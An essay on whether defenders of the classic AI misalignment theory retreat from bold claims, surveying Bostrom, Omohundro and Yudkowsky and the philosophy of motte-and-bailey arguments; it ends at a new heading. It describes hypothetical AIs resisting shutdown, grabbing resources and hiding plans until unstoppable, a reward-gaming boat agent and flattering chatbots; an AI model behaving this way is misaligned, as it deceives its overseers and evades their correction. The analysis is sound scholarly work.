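# Motte-and-bailey charges and the question of which texts state the classic theory of AI misalignment

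## What the classic theory of AI misalignment says and who wrote it

The classic theory of AI misalignment is a set of arguments that a small group of authors developed between roughly 2000 and 2018. They concluded that advanced artificial intelligence would by default pursue goals harmful to humans, even if nobody intended it. "Misalignment" means that a machine pursues something other than what its makers want from it. The authors wrote before the rise of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their work appeared in blogs, conference proceedings, technical reports, a wiki and one famous book.

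Now that people can compare the theory with working AI systems, they disagree about what it predicted. Critics accuse its defenders of a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim (the bailey) and retreating to a cautious one (the motte) when the bold claim is challenged. Defenders reply that the careful authors never made the bold claim. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what was claimed, who claimed it, and how strongly.

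### The main claims

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where it is a claim about which agents are possible. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. In that sense, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about the decimals of pi, or about the number of paperclips in the universe. The "paperclip maximizer" has become the stock example. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

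*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these shared tendencies "drives". In a talk on the paper, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot resists being switched off because it could then play no more chess, which its goal ranks below almost any other outcome. It also copies itself to other machines and takes resources, because both let it play more chess. It does all this even though its programmers never gave it a desire to survive or gain power. Bostrom's list of convergent means is similar: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. He notes that even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips might not limit the resources an agent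 seeks, since an agent with nothing else to do could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32.

Omohundro used economics to explain why a machine might be expected to pursue one goal tirelessly. A *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by her own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can rule out traps of this kind only by acting as if it were maximizing the average of some utility function, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is. Omohundro inferred that machines able to rewrite themselves would remove such inconsistencies and come close to that ideal. Bostrom was more reserved, arguing that an agent loses little by keeping some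 inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone ready to exploit them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report that later writers have attacked the step from avoiding exploitation to maximizing utility, and regard the debate as open.

*Complexity of value* is the claim that no short description captures what humans care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated it in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a short summary of MIRI's views. He put it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. The program for human preferences would be long, so a machine with randomly chosen goals would be very unlikely to share them. He also stated the *fragility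 of value*, the claim that getting 90% of the description right does not secure 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number does not reach someone who is 90% similar to him. In *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 blog post, he imagined a mind that had almost every human value but lacked the dislike of repetition, and so would replay one perfect experience until the end of time. These claims give rise to the *value specification problem*, which is how to give a machine a usable function that ranks outcomes as humans would.

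*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the *intelligence explosion* to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly leave humans behind. Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers later gave fuller arguments. According to Bales and colleagues, both assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on this assumption. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable, fifty generations multiply capability more than a hundredfold. If the gain halves each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain levels off at about 21%. *Fast takeoff* is the further claim that AI would jump suddenly from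 below human ability to far above it. Someone could reject fast takeoff and still accept a feedback loop that takes decades.

The last claim is that people would see an AI behave well until it was strong enough not to, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and earning money. When it becomes clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the plan until nobody can stop it.

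### How the claims combine

Orthogonality alone predicts nothing about any actual machine, and a machine that seeks power is no great threat if it stays weak. The argument for catastrophe needs several claims at once. In July 2014 John Danaher took apart the central chapter of Bostrom's book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), and set out the steps roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every rival, and so be in a position to shape the future.
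2. Its final goals could be almost anything.
3. It would probably have reason to gather resources without limit, whatever those goals were.
4. Humans consist of useful resources and depend on many more to stay alive.
5. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

Fast takeoff supports step 1, since a project that leaps ahead leaves its rivals no time to catch up. The remaining claims answer obvious objections. One objection is that developers would test such a machine before releasing it. Bostrom answers with the treacherous turn: a friendly machine and an unfriendly one would both behave nicely under test. Danaher finds this answer plausible but sees a drawback, because it seems to follow that no amount of good behaviour could ever rule out the danger. He could not tell whether Bostrom accepted that consequence. Another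 objection is that developers would give the machine good goals, and complexity of value is the answer to it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a machine told to "make people happy" will just turn their pleasure centres up to maximum.

Danaher qualifies the conclusion with "could", but other authors put the same argument more strongly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that "most goals would put the agent at odds with human interests". Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises the MIRI version as holding that a superintelligence will inevitably want to kill everyone. All three versions use much the same premises but draw conclusions of different strength, and motte-and-bailey charges against the theory are based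 on that difference.

### Authors and texts

Yudkowsky is the central figure. By Collier's account, he founded his institute to build a superintelligence and soon came to fear what he had set out to build. From November 2006 he wrote on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to a history on the EA Forum, he founded the community blog LessWrong in March 2009, seeded with his earlier posts. The posts are informal and rely heavily on one another. In *Value is Fragile*, an extreme case, Yudkowsky says that the main claim relies on 75% of his *Overcoming Bias* posts, declines to summarise them, and just states the conclusion. He also wrote for academic readers. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) appeared in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. In 2013 MIRI published his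 long argument with Hanson about the intelligence explosion, or "foom" in slang, as a book titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Omohundro published his paper on AI drives in 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a few months after posting it online. Bostrom adapted its central idea in a 2012 article for the journal *Minds and Machines* and included it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. These are the texts philosophers usually cite.

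MIRI's technical reports are another genre. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda of December 2014 gives the case for danger in about a paragraph, then turns to research problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. Six supporting papers went with it, including one on value learning (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). By July 2016 MIRI had a second agenda, on systems that learn from data, and planned to spend about half its time on it (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016).

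Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and others also explained alignment concepts on Arbital, a website intended to succeed Wikipedia, from about 2015 to 2017. The project closed in 2017, and its pages went largely unread until the LessWrong team imported them. The team's reading list, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, includes a page defending the orthogonality thesis against an objection and others on why a machine's best-scoring plan tends to be weird and extreme.

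### How language models differ from the systems the authors pictured

These texts typically describe a machine whose goal is a separate part of it. Omohundro thought it critical for a self-improving system to represent its utility function explicitly and guard it against change. Collier recalls that the systems in Yudkowsky's early posts were hand-coded, each with its own architecture. Yudkowsky was highly sceptical of neural networks for years, and has since admitted that this was a mistake.

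Developers make a language model from a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. They adjust these numbers until the network predicts human-written text well, then use examples and ratings of its answers to train it to do what users ask, all without writing down a utility function. When a user types a request in ordinary words, the model's response reflects patterns in how people write, including what they usually mean by such a request.

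Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), thinks the argument from fragile value is weaker when AI systems learn values from data instead of having them written down by hand. She compares leaving boredom out of a list of human values to leaving the nose out of a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but a network trained on photographs of faces almost never does. She guesses that writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the plan changed.

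The contrast is less clear than this suggests. Omohundro said in his talk that he didn't care whether a system was built from neural nets or theorem provers, since all faced the same pressures. Soares and Fallenstein were already looking for agents that learn what to value. Learning also brings its own failures. Bales and colleagues describe a system that developers trained to win a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of racing. A defender can fairly say that the theory never required hand-written goals. Collier complains that the conclusion has stayed the same while the reasons for it have changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would design AI piece by piece, and he expected it to have alien values. In 2025 he and Soares still expected alien values, and one reason they gave was that people don't design AI that way.

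Collier's evidence on how models treat their users dates from September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. She judged overt hostility vanishingly rare. In the failures she describes, chatbots flatter people, sometimes into dependency or even psychosis, for the familiar reason that flattery keeps them using the product. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* likewise finds that models trained to imitate human text do not behave as one would expect from the classic arguments. It is harder to say how much this counts against the theory, because anyone who takes the treacherous turn seriously already expected weak systems to behave well. Collier herself agrees that methods that made a 2023 chatbot behave well may not work on more capable and autonomous successors.

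### Why anyone scores the theory

Nobody could learn from the event that would settle whether the theory is right, because it would be too late. People therefore judge the theory by what it implied about things they can already observe, and that record affects how far they trust its other forecasts. Policy depends on that trust. Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while leading developers use tens of thousands of chips in a single training run. Someone deciding whether to back such a law has good reason to ask how accurate the reasoning behind it has been so far.

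Any score, however, depends on which texts count as the theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", which leaves a critic without a standard argument to answer. If the text is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, the theory says that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless machines inherit human morals reliably and in detail, whereas if it is the conclusions of Bostrom's 2012 paper, the theory says that one cannot blithely assume a superintelligence will share human values. The second question is whether people who now defend a claim like Bostrom's used to make one like Yudkowsky's, and now argue as if they never had.

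## What a motte-and-bailey charge claims

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte-and-bailey doctrine" to criticise postmodernism in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). He complained that people kept believing postmodernist doctrines even though philosophers kept refuting them. Instead of writing another refutation, he named five rhetorical manoeuvres that he held responsible, so that readers could recognise them. Of the five, the motte-and-bailey doctrine is the one that caught on.

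### The castle and the truism

A motte-and-bailey castle was a medieval stronghold with a stone tower on a mound (the motte) and pleasant land around it (the bailey), enclosed by a ditch. People wanted to live on the land because the tower was dark and damp. The ditch could stop a small band of raiders, but when a larger force came, the defenders retreated to the tower until the attackers left, then moved back out. In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a claim that its holders want but can defend only lightly, and the motte is a claim that they can defend easily but don't much want.

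The simplest case is what Shackel calls a *Troll's Truism*, an ambiguous sentence with one reading that is exciting but false and another that is true but trivial. "Morality is socially constructed" seems to mean that nothing is really right or wrong. The speaker then explains that "morality" here means people's beliefs about right and wrong, which they obviously pick up from one another.

One of Shackel's examples comes from the Sokal affair. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a hoax article in which he pretended to hold postmodernist doctrines, including the denial of an external world whose properties are independent of humanity. The literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that of course the world is real and independent of our observations, and that people construct only the vocabularies in which they describe it. Shackel reads this as a retreat from the exciting falsehood to the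 trivial truth. But the bold claim comes from Sokal's parody, which weakens the example, because Fish could answer that no sociologist of science ever said it. Shackel has a stronger example in Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who made both claims themselves. They called their book *The Social Construction of Reality* and explained early on that they meant the construction of belief.

### Foucault on truth

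Shackel's worked example is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that "truth is already power". Foucault also wrote that scientific institutions produce truth under constant economic and political pressure, and that the intellectual's task is to change the regime that produces it. These sentences seem to make the startling claim that the facts themselves depend on who is in charge. But Foucault also told readers that he used "truth" to mean, roughly, an ordered set of procedures for producing, regulating and circulating statements.

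Shackel substitutes this definition into the bold sentences, so that "Truth is already power" becomes "the procedures by which a society produces statements are already power". The remark about scientific institutions then means that money and politics influence which statements those institutions put into circulation, which few people would dispute. Shackel calls the device "Humpty Dumptying", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who insists that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean.

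An admirer might answer that Foucault was proposing a theory of truth and was not redefining a word. On that theory, a statement is true if and only if social procedures of the right kind have produced it. Shackel replies with a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that any adequate theory of truth must imply every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Suppose we are living in antiquity. Then:

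1. "The sun revolves around the earth" is true if and only if society has produced that belief (the theory).
2. Society has produced that belief (a fact about antiquity).
3. So "the sun revolves around the earth" is true.
4. "The sun revolves around the earth" is true if and only if the sun revolves around the earth (Tarski's condition).
5. So the sun revolves around the earth.

Foucault's sentences are mundane if he was redefining the word "truth" and false if he was describing truth itself. Shackel complains that they are appealing because of the false reading and easy to defend because of the mundane one.

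Several people later defended Foucault by pointing to his definition. Shackel replied in 2014 that this gets the matter backwards, because if Foucault had only wanted to discuss procedures for producing statements, he would have had no reason to call them "truth". That is a good argument about why the bold reading attracts people, but weaker evidence of a retreat. By Shackel's own page references, the definition is on page 132 and the bold passages are on pages 131 and 133, so anyone reading straight through would have seen them together. Shackel describes a position to which Foucault "may retreat", but doesn't quote him retreating to it.

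### A doctrine and the fallacies it permits

By September 2014 bloggers were applying the idea to politics and religion, and some called it a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. Shackel rejected both descriptions in a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. A fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions, not an argument. Equivocation means giving a word two meanings where the reasoning needs one. Troll's Truisms do equivocate, but most motte-and-bailey doctrines don't need to. For example, someone who tells patients that a diet cures cancer, but tells a sceptical doctor that it cheers patients up, uses every word in its ordinary sense.

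Such a doctrine makes certain fallacies easy to commit. Shackel gives the crudest one the form "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which a speaker argues for the cautious claim and then treats the bold one as proved. He sees something similar when a speaker advances the bold claim and falls back on the cautious one in response to critics. The distinction between doctrine and fallacy affects who is open to the charge, since a fallacy needs a single argument, whereas Shackel thinks one can criticise the adherents of a doctrine even when different people put forward its two parts.

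### Alexander's version and the weak man

Scott Alexander, the blogger who did most to popularise the term, restated the idea that November in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* on Slate Star Codex. In his version, you make a bold, controversial statement. When somebody challenges it, you fall back on an obvious one, say that this is what you meant all along, and treat the challenger as silly for objecting. When the argument is over, you go back to the bold statement. Alexander's wording makes it clearer than the castle image does that the defender misrepresents what he said before.

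One of Alexander's examples is close to the classic theory of AI misalignment. He says some people predict with certainty that there will be a technological "singularity", because the word just means a time when technology is too different to imagine. Hardly anyone would deny that technology will probably get strange. The rest of the time, these people use the word to mean an intelligence explosion, which is far less certain and needs much more evidence. Alexander names nobody and quotes nothing, so the example doesn't show how common the habit was.

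It also doesn't quite fit his own definition, because his singularity believers win agreement to a weak claim and then carry the certainty over to a strong one, rather than falling back under attack. Shackel calls this "Motte, therefore Bailey". Boudry's *Here be Dragons* (2011) recounts that the philosopher André Kukla had already named both directions in 2000. In a "switcheroo", you argue for a weak version of a hypothesis and from then on pretend to have established a strong one. In a "reverse switcheroo", you start with the strong version, fall back on the weak one when challenged, and pretend you meant the weak one from the start. A critic can show a switcheroo from a single text whose conclusion is stronger than its arguments support, but showing a reverse switcheroo takes at least two statements, one from before the criticism and one from after it.

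Alexander credits a friend with noticing that the charge is the mirror image of another complaint, *weak-manning*. Unlike a straw man, a weak man is a position that somebody really holds, but it represents its side badly, as when a critic of religion picks out believers who want to kill gay people and concludes that everyone should be an atheist. In a debate with the Pope, this critic would be replacing a defensible position with a poor one to attack it, whereas the defender in a motte-and-bailey replaces a poor position with a defensible one to protect it. So if one person defends feminism as the view that women are people, and another attacks it as the view that all men are terrible, the first can accuse the second of weak-manning and the second can accuse the first of a motte-and-bailey. In a dispute about AI, a defender who quotes a journal article and a critic who quotes a blog post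 can accuse each other in the same way, and both may be sincere.

A critic can also use the label to avoid an argument. Randy Harris's *Commentary on Shackel* (2003) responded to an early version of Shackel's work at a conference at the University of Windsor. Harris was concerned with charity in interpretation. He worried that a critic who is content to catch an opponent retreating may try to understand the opponent's position only as far as an attack requires.

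Slate Star Codex recommends giving up the vague word and arguing about a specific proposition, since it should then be obvious when somebody changes the subject. This is sound advice for people who want to know whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but it doesn't help much with a dispute about what someone claimed in the past. Two people can agree today on a precise proposition about AI and still disagree about whether a third person asserted it in 2008, which they can settle only by checking the texts from 2008.

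### Deflationary revision

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman came to the same manoeuvre by studying pseudoscience and how belief systems survive repeated refutation. Boudry presents their joint work in his doctoral thesis. An *immunizing strategy*, in their terms, is an argument that believers bring in from outside to protect a belief system from evidence or criticism. An *epistemic defence mechanism* is a feature of the belief system itself that has the same effect. One way to protect a theory is *deflationary revision*. When a theory that at first looked specific and exciting runs into trouble, its advocates reinterpret it as something trivial or uninteresting. Boudry and Braeckman identify this with the retreat to Shackel's motte.

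Jehovah's Witnesses are a clear case. After a prediction that Christ would return in 1873–74 failed, believers said that he had returned as an invisible spirit. Sigmund Freud is a subtler one. He taught that repressed libido, by which he meant sexual desire, causes all neuroses, and he derided colleagues who compromised on the point. The "war neuroses" of soldiers after the First World War were hard to explain that way. Freud then stretched "libido" to cover a general self-love, and elsewhere likened it to what Plato called Eros and St Paul called love. The claim that libido causes every neurosis survived, but it now meant much less. The example is persuasive because Freud's earlier strictness rules out the defence that he had always used the word broadly.

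Horoscopes differ from a motte-and-bailey. Their predictions are vague enough to fit many events, and readers later remember the striking matches. Nobody has to retreat to a weaker claim, because the predictions were weak from the start. A critic who finds that an old text was too vague to count as a prediction has found a real fault in it, but hasn't shown that anyone retreated from a stronger claim.

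Scientists can legitimately change a theory to fit the evidence. Boudry follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that every scientific research programme surrounds its central claims with auxiliary assumptions, which scientists adjust when observations conflict with predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's physics and proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, which observers then found. An adjustment is a fault when its only effect is to save the theory. Deflation, which replaces a claim with a weaker one, usually has only that effect, because a weaker claim rules out fewer observations.

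Boudry admits that when someone belatedly weakens a claim, it can be hard to tell whether they are revising it or only explaining something that was ambiguous all along, and he leaves the question open. He also thinks that believers need not be scheming, and that much of the appearance of strategy may come from the structure of the beliefs. Shackel, by contrast, writes of "dishonest devices". Boudry's view is more practical for scoring a theory, because a critic can show that a retreat took place without proving that anybody planned it.

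### Four conditions that a critic can check

Drawing on these accounts, we can break the charge into four factual claims:

1. Somebody who held the doctrine asserted the bold claim.
2. The bold claim did some work, by persuading people or shaping their plans.
3. Under criticism, a defender presented the cautious claim as the original one.
4. Later, adherents went back to the bold claim without any new argument for it.

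Boudry's account of Michael Behe, a leading advocate of intelligent design, covers all four. Behe calls a biological system "irreducibly complex" if it stops working when any one part is missing. He asserted that any precursor lacking a part would be "by definition non-functional", and concluded that natural selection could not have built such systems. Critics pointed out that evolution often takes indirect routes and reuses parts that once did other jobs. According to Boudry, Behe then fell back on the modest claim that some biological systems stop working when they lose a part, but went on using the concept as though it posed a major problem for evolutionary theory.

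A critic needs the defender's own words and their date to check the first condition. A headline, a parody or another critic's paraphrase is not enough, so the exchange between Sokal and Fish proves less than Shackel wanted.

It is harder to establish whether an argument depends on the bold claim, but Shackel's treatment of Foucault suggests a method. Wherever the author relied on the bold claim, a critic can substitute the cautious one and check whether the conclusion still follows. Behe's argument fails this test, since the fact that a system breaks without one of its parts doesn't show how the system evolved. If the conclusion still follows, the bold claim was probably an exaggeration that the argument didn't need, and a critic who makes much of it is close to weak-manning. Even then, the exaggeration may have persuaded readers, which this method doesn't test.

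The third condition is that the defender says or clearly implies that they had been making the modest claim from the beginning. Merely asserting something modest after a criticism doesn't meet this condition.

Critics often leave out the return to the bold claim, although it is essential to Shackel's castle analogy, in which the defenders retreat to the tower so that they can retake the land. Without a return, a critic can still complain that a defender has misdescribed the past. This matters when people judge a theory by its track record, because the defender has in effect erased a failed prediction. But it is a lesser charge than saying that the doctrine survives because its defenders switch back and forth between claims. A return also doesn't count if the defender has found better arguments in the meantime. Defenders can also switch claims according to their audience. A reader commenting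 on Shackel's 2014 post described cranks who tell the public alarming stories about vaccines or genetically modified crops but, when experts challenge them, say only that the science is uncertain.

### Retreat and three things that resemble it

To an observer, a retreat can look just like an honest change of mind. Suppose an engineer writes in the local newspaper in 2010 that the town's dam will fail within ten years, and the council buys forty houses downstream because of her article. In 2021 the dam is still standing, and a reporter asks her about it.

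She *retreats* if she answers, "I only ever said that old dams are risky, and nobody can deny that." If she tells a public meeting the following spring, without new measurements, that the dam is about to fail, the case meets all four conditions.

She makes an *open revision* if she answers, "I said it would fail by 2020, and I was wrong. I overestimated the seepage. I now think there is about a one-in-twenty chance of failure in the next ten years." Her new position may be exactly the one she would have retreated to, but she has left the failed forecast on the record, where the council can use it to decide how far to trust her next one.

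In another version of the story, her article said the dam *could* fail within ten years *unless* the council repaired the spillway. An editor put "Dam will fail by 2020" above it, and the council repaired the spillway in 2012. In 2021 she *corrects a misreading* by pointing to the article. Anyone can check her answer, and if she has described the article correctly, the charge fails at the first condition. The case is harder if the article was ambiguous, which is Boudry's open question again. Then it helps to look at what she did at the time. If she saw the headline, gave interviews under it and accepted the council's thanks, her later correction deserves less weight than if she had written to the editor that week.

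A *change of emphasis* is different again. Suppose her 2010 article forecast the failure and also recommended a warning siren. By 2018 she talks almost entirely about the siren, because the council might buy one, but she hasn't withdrawn or denied the forecast. A reporter can test this by asking whether she still expects the dam to fail by 2020. She has only changed the subject of her speeches if she says yes, but she has retreated if she says she never expected it.

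### Is the diagnosis fatal?

Diagnosing a motte-and-bailey doctrine refutes neither its cautious claim nor its bold one. It shows that support for the cautious claim doesn't carry over to the bold one, and leaves open whether the bold one has support of its own. Shackel therefore went too far in calling the diagnosis "invariably fatal". His reason was that people who know the doctrine then see that it survived only by going back and forth between the two claims. But Shackel had to draw on Tarski to show that Foucault's bold claim, read as a theory of truth, was false.

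Shackel also makes the diagnosis too easy. At one point he says a theory may qualify just by having a core of defensible but unexciting doctrines surrounded by exciting ones that are only lightly defensible. Most growing fields of research fit that description, since they have settled results surrounded by a good deal of speculation. People also differ in how well they can defend the speculation, so a student who falls back on the textbook may only be less well prepared than her professor. The fault lies in switching back and forth between the exciting doctrines and the defensible ones, and a critic has to document that switching.

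The bigger problem is that Shackel's mottes are all trivial, so a doctrine that loses its bold claim has little left to offer. But a cautious claim can be true and important. The debate over effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, provides an example. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* quotes the writer Freddie deBoer, who calls the movement "a shell game" because its stated aims are so banal that everyone who sincerely tries to be charitable shares them. Alexander's subtitle summarizes his answer: many alcoholics want to quit in principle, but only some join Alcoholics Anonymous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, he imagines answering a complaint about donations to "weird sci-fi charities" by asking whether the critic gives 10% of their income to normal ones.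 The question doesn't defend the weird charities, but it shows that people can agree with a modest principle without acting on it.

Some effective altruists go further and deny that they have retreated. They say they want people to adopt the modest view, that helping others effectively should be one of the projects in a person's life, alongside others such as family and work. Shackel defined the motte as a position that its holders don't want. So if these effective altruists are right, the modest view isn't a motte, and the critic has attributed to them a bailey they don't hold. Their reply suggests two tests: whether the defender would be satisfied if the critic accepted the cautious claim and acted on it, and whether the defender can justify everything she recommends without the bold claim.

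The engineer's case shows why both tests are needed. A one-in-twenty chance that a dam will burst above a town is a good reason to install a siren. The cautious claim is enough if she asks only for a siren, but she may need the bold one if she wants the council to evacuate the town, even if people agree that dams are risky. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a modest chance of catastrophe from AI can easily justify more safety research, but a ban on large computing clusters is much more costly and may need a stronger claim behind it.

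## When the bold claim and the cautious claim have different authors

The classic theory of AI misalignment had many authors, and far more people have repeated their arguments. When a critic complains that "the AI safety people" used to predict doom and now talk only of risk, the two statements may come from different people. If so, it isn't obvious that any of them has done anything wrong.

### The defence and Shackel's reply

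Step by step, the defence goes like this:

1. To retreat is to make a bold claim, and then under criticism to defend a cautious one as if it had been one's claim all along.
2. So only someone who made the bold claim can retreat from it.
3. The people who now defend the cautious claim never made the bold one.
4. So none of them has retreated.

A critic can attack premise 3 by finding someone who made both claims. Shackel had seen bloggers use this defence by 2014, and he agreed that it works against an accusation of fallacy. But his own complaint was about doctrines, and he thinks a critic can fairly hold to account everyone who professes one, without finding such a person. He wants to expose "true believers" who advance the bold claim while other adherents give them cover by defending the cautious one.

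Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute the defence's conclusion, because Shackel has pointed to a different fault and hasn't shown that anyone misdescribed their own past. Suppose a company claims in its brochure that a pill cures arthritis, and the company's chemist tells a regulator that the pill contains vitamin D, which bones need. The chemist has told the truth and hasn't retreated from any claim. But the brochure sells more pills because a respectable chemist vouches for the product, and the regulator may reasonably ask her whether she believes the brochure.

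The chemist has to answer because she and the brochure's writer work for the same firm. For Shackel, declared adherence serves the same purpose among people who have no common employer.

### Declaring adherence without a creed

Shackel has used two standards for who adheres to a doctrine. In 2005 he counted as "postmodernists" many people who didn't use the name, including post-structuralists and some sociologists of knowledge, because he thought they shared a doctrine that rationality is whatever we make it. By 2014 he was writing about people who *declare* their adherence. The later standard is fairer, because if critics decide who belongs, they can group the boldest speaker with the most careful one and then accuse both of inconsistency. But someone who has argued for every part of a doctrine holds it, and shouldn't escape criticism by refusing the label.

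Catholics recite a creed, so a critic can look up what they have affirmed. People who worry about AI have no equivalent, and Barnett and colleagues complained that they could find no text that unifies the field. Someone who calls herself an AI safety researcher commits herself to little more than a subject. She commits herself to more if she recommends a text as correct, and not just as interesting or historically important. A researcher who tells newcomers that *Value is Fragile* is correct, for example, is also making Yudkowsky's bold claim about the future.

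Signing a statement is the clearest way to declare a view, but it commits the signer only to the statement's text. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, as a signer. The statement gives no probability of extinction and no theory of what machines will want, so if one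 signer has made a wild forecast, a critic can't attribute it to the others.

Finding out what else signers believe requires asking them. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed a sample of experts who were early signers of another open letter from the institute, which called for a pause on advanced AI development. Each expert read and approved the summary of what they had said. Nobody could do this for 50,000 people, but a critic who wants to attribute a bold claim to a particular signer could email that person to ask.

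### Crowds that look like one evasive person

Screwtape's *Mob and Bailey* (2023), a post on LessWrong, contains a dialogue in which Amy doubts that tautologies are useful. Bob explains politely that they help him organise his thoughts, then tells her to go soak her head. He seems to be switching between a modest defence of tautologies and contempt for anyone who doesn't understand them. Screwtape then repeats the dialogue in the same words but gives the rude lines to a third speaker, Bella, so no one is switching between the two positions.

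Online, readers can easily mistake the second conversation for the first, because messages go by quickly and several people may have the same icon. Screwtape thinks even readers who know they are dealing with a crowd can make this mistake. If a dozen Bellas exploit every concession Amy makes to Bob, Bob starts to look as if he is there to win concessions for them.

*Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation*, another LessWrong post, describes a larger group, in which three people argue for a bold claim, three for a slightly different bold claim, four for a cautious claim, and two for a variation on the cautious claim. None of the twelve is equivocating, so telling them to stop would be useless. A critic also has more work to do than it seems, because refuting one bold claim doesn't refute the other. "AI will certainly kill everyone" and "AI will probably kill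 everyone if companies build it with today's methods" sound alike, but evidence against the first may not count against the second. The post offers no solution. A footnote jokingly sets readers the exercise of producing such a group on purpose, by designing a pair of claims and getting believers in each to gather in the same places.

If people can do this on purpose, those who haven't will find it hard to prove it. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, describes a kind of conversation he has found very frustrating. A critic tells him that LessWrong's style of rationality means basing every decision on explicit calculation. He links to articles in which its advocates recommend using emotion and intuition too. The critic replies that those articles are only the motte, and can then dismiss any further evidence in the same way.

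Sotala then imagines three groups. Group A always makes a sensible claim, group B always makes a crazy one, and group C makes the crazy claim but falls back on the sensible one when challenged. When a member of group A truthfully says that she has only made the sensible claim, her critic answers with genuine quotations from group C. She can hardly prove that she isn't in group C, or that A and B haven't agreed to split the two claims between them. Sotala mentions the youth wings of Finnish political parties, which often make more radical claims than the parties do. Some of this is probably deliberate and some is just youth, but outsiders can't tell how much of each. He can't remember a discussion that a motte-and-bailey accusation improved, though he doesn't say that nobody should ever make one.

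He is right that nobody can disprove a secret division of labour. But a critic can check the narrower accusation that a particular person made the crazy claim in one year and denied it in another, and the accused can rebut it by producing what she wrote. The critic in the conversation would have argued better if he had named a member of group C.

Screwtape recommends picking one person, asking what that person believes, and ignoring everyone else. This works well for someone who wants to know whether tautologies are useful. It is less helpful to a legislator who wants to know how reliable a body of argument has been, because she can't learn what other defenders forecast ten years ago from what one defender believes today. A commenter on the post objected that people sometimes need to address a group's collective behaviour. Screwtape agreed for organisations with a clear structure, where one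 can find out who makes the decisions, but not for loose groupings such as deists.

### A hundred defenders

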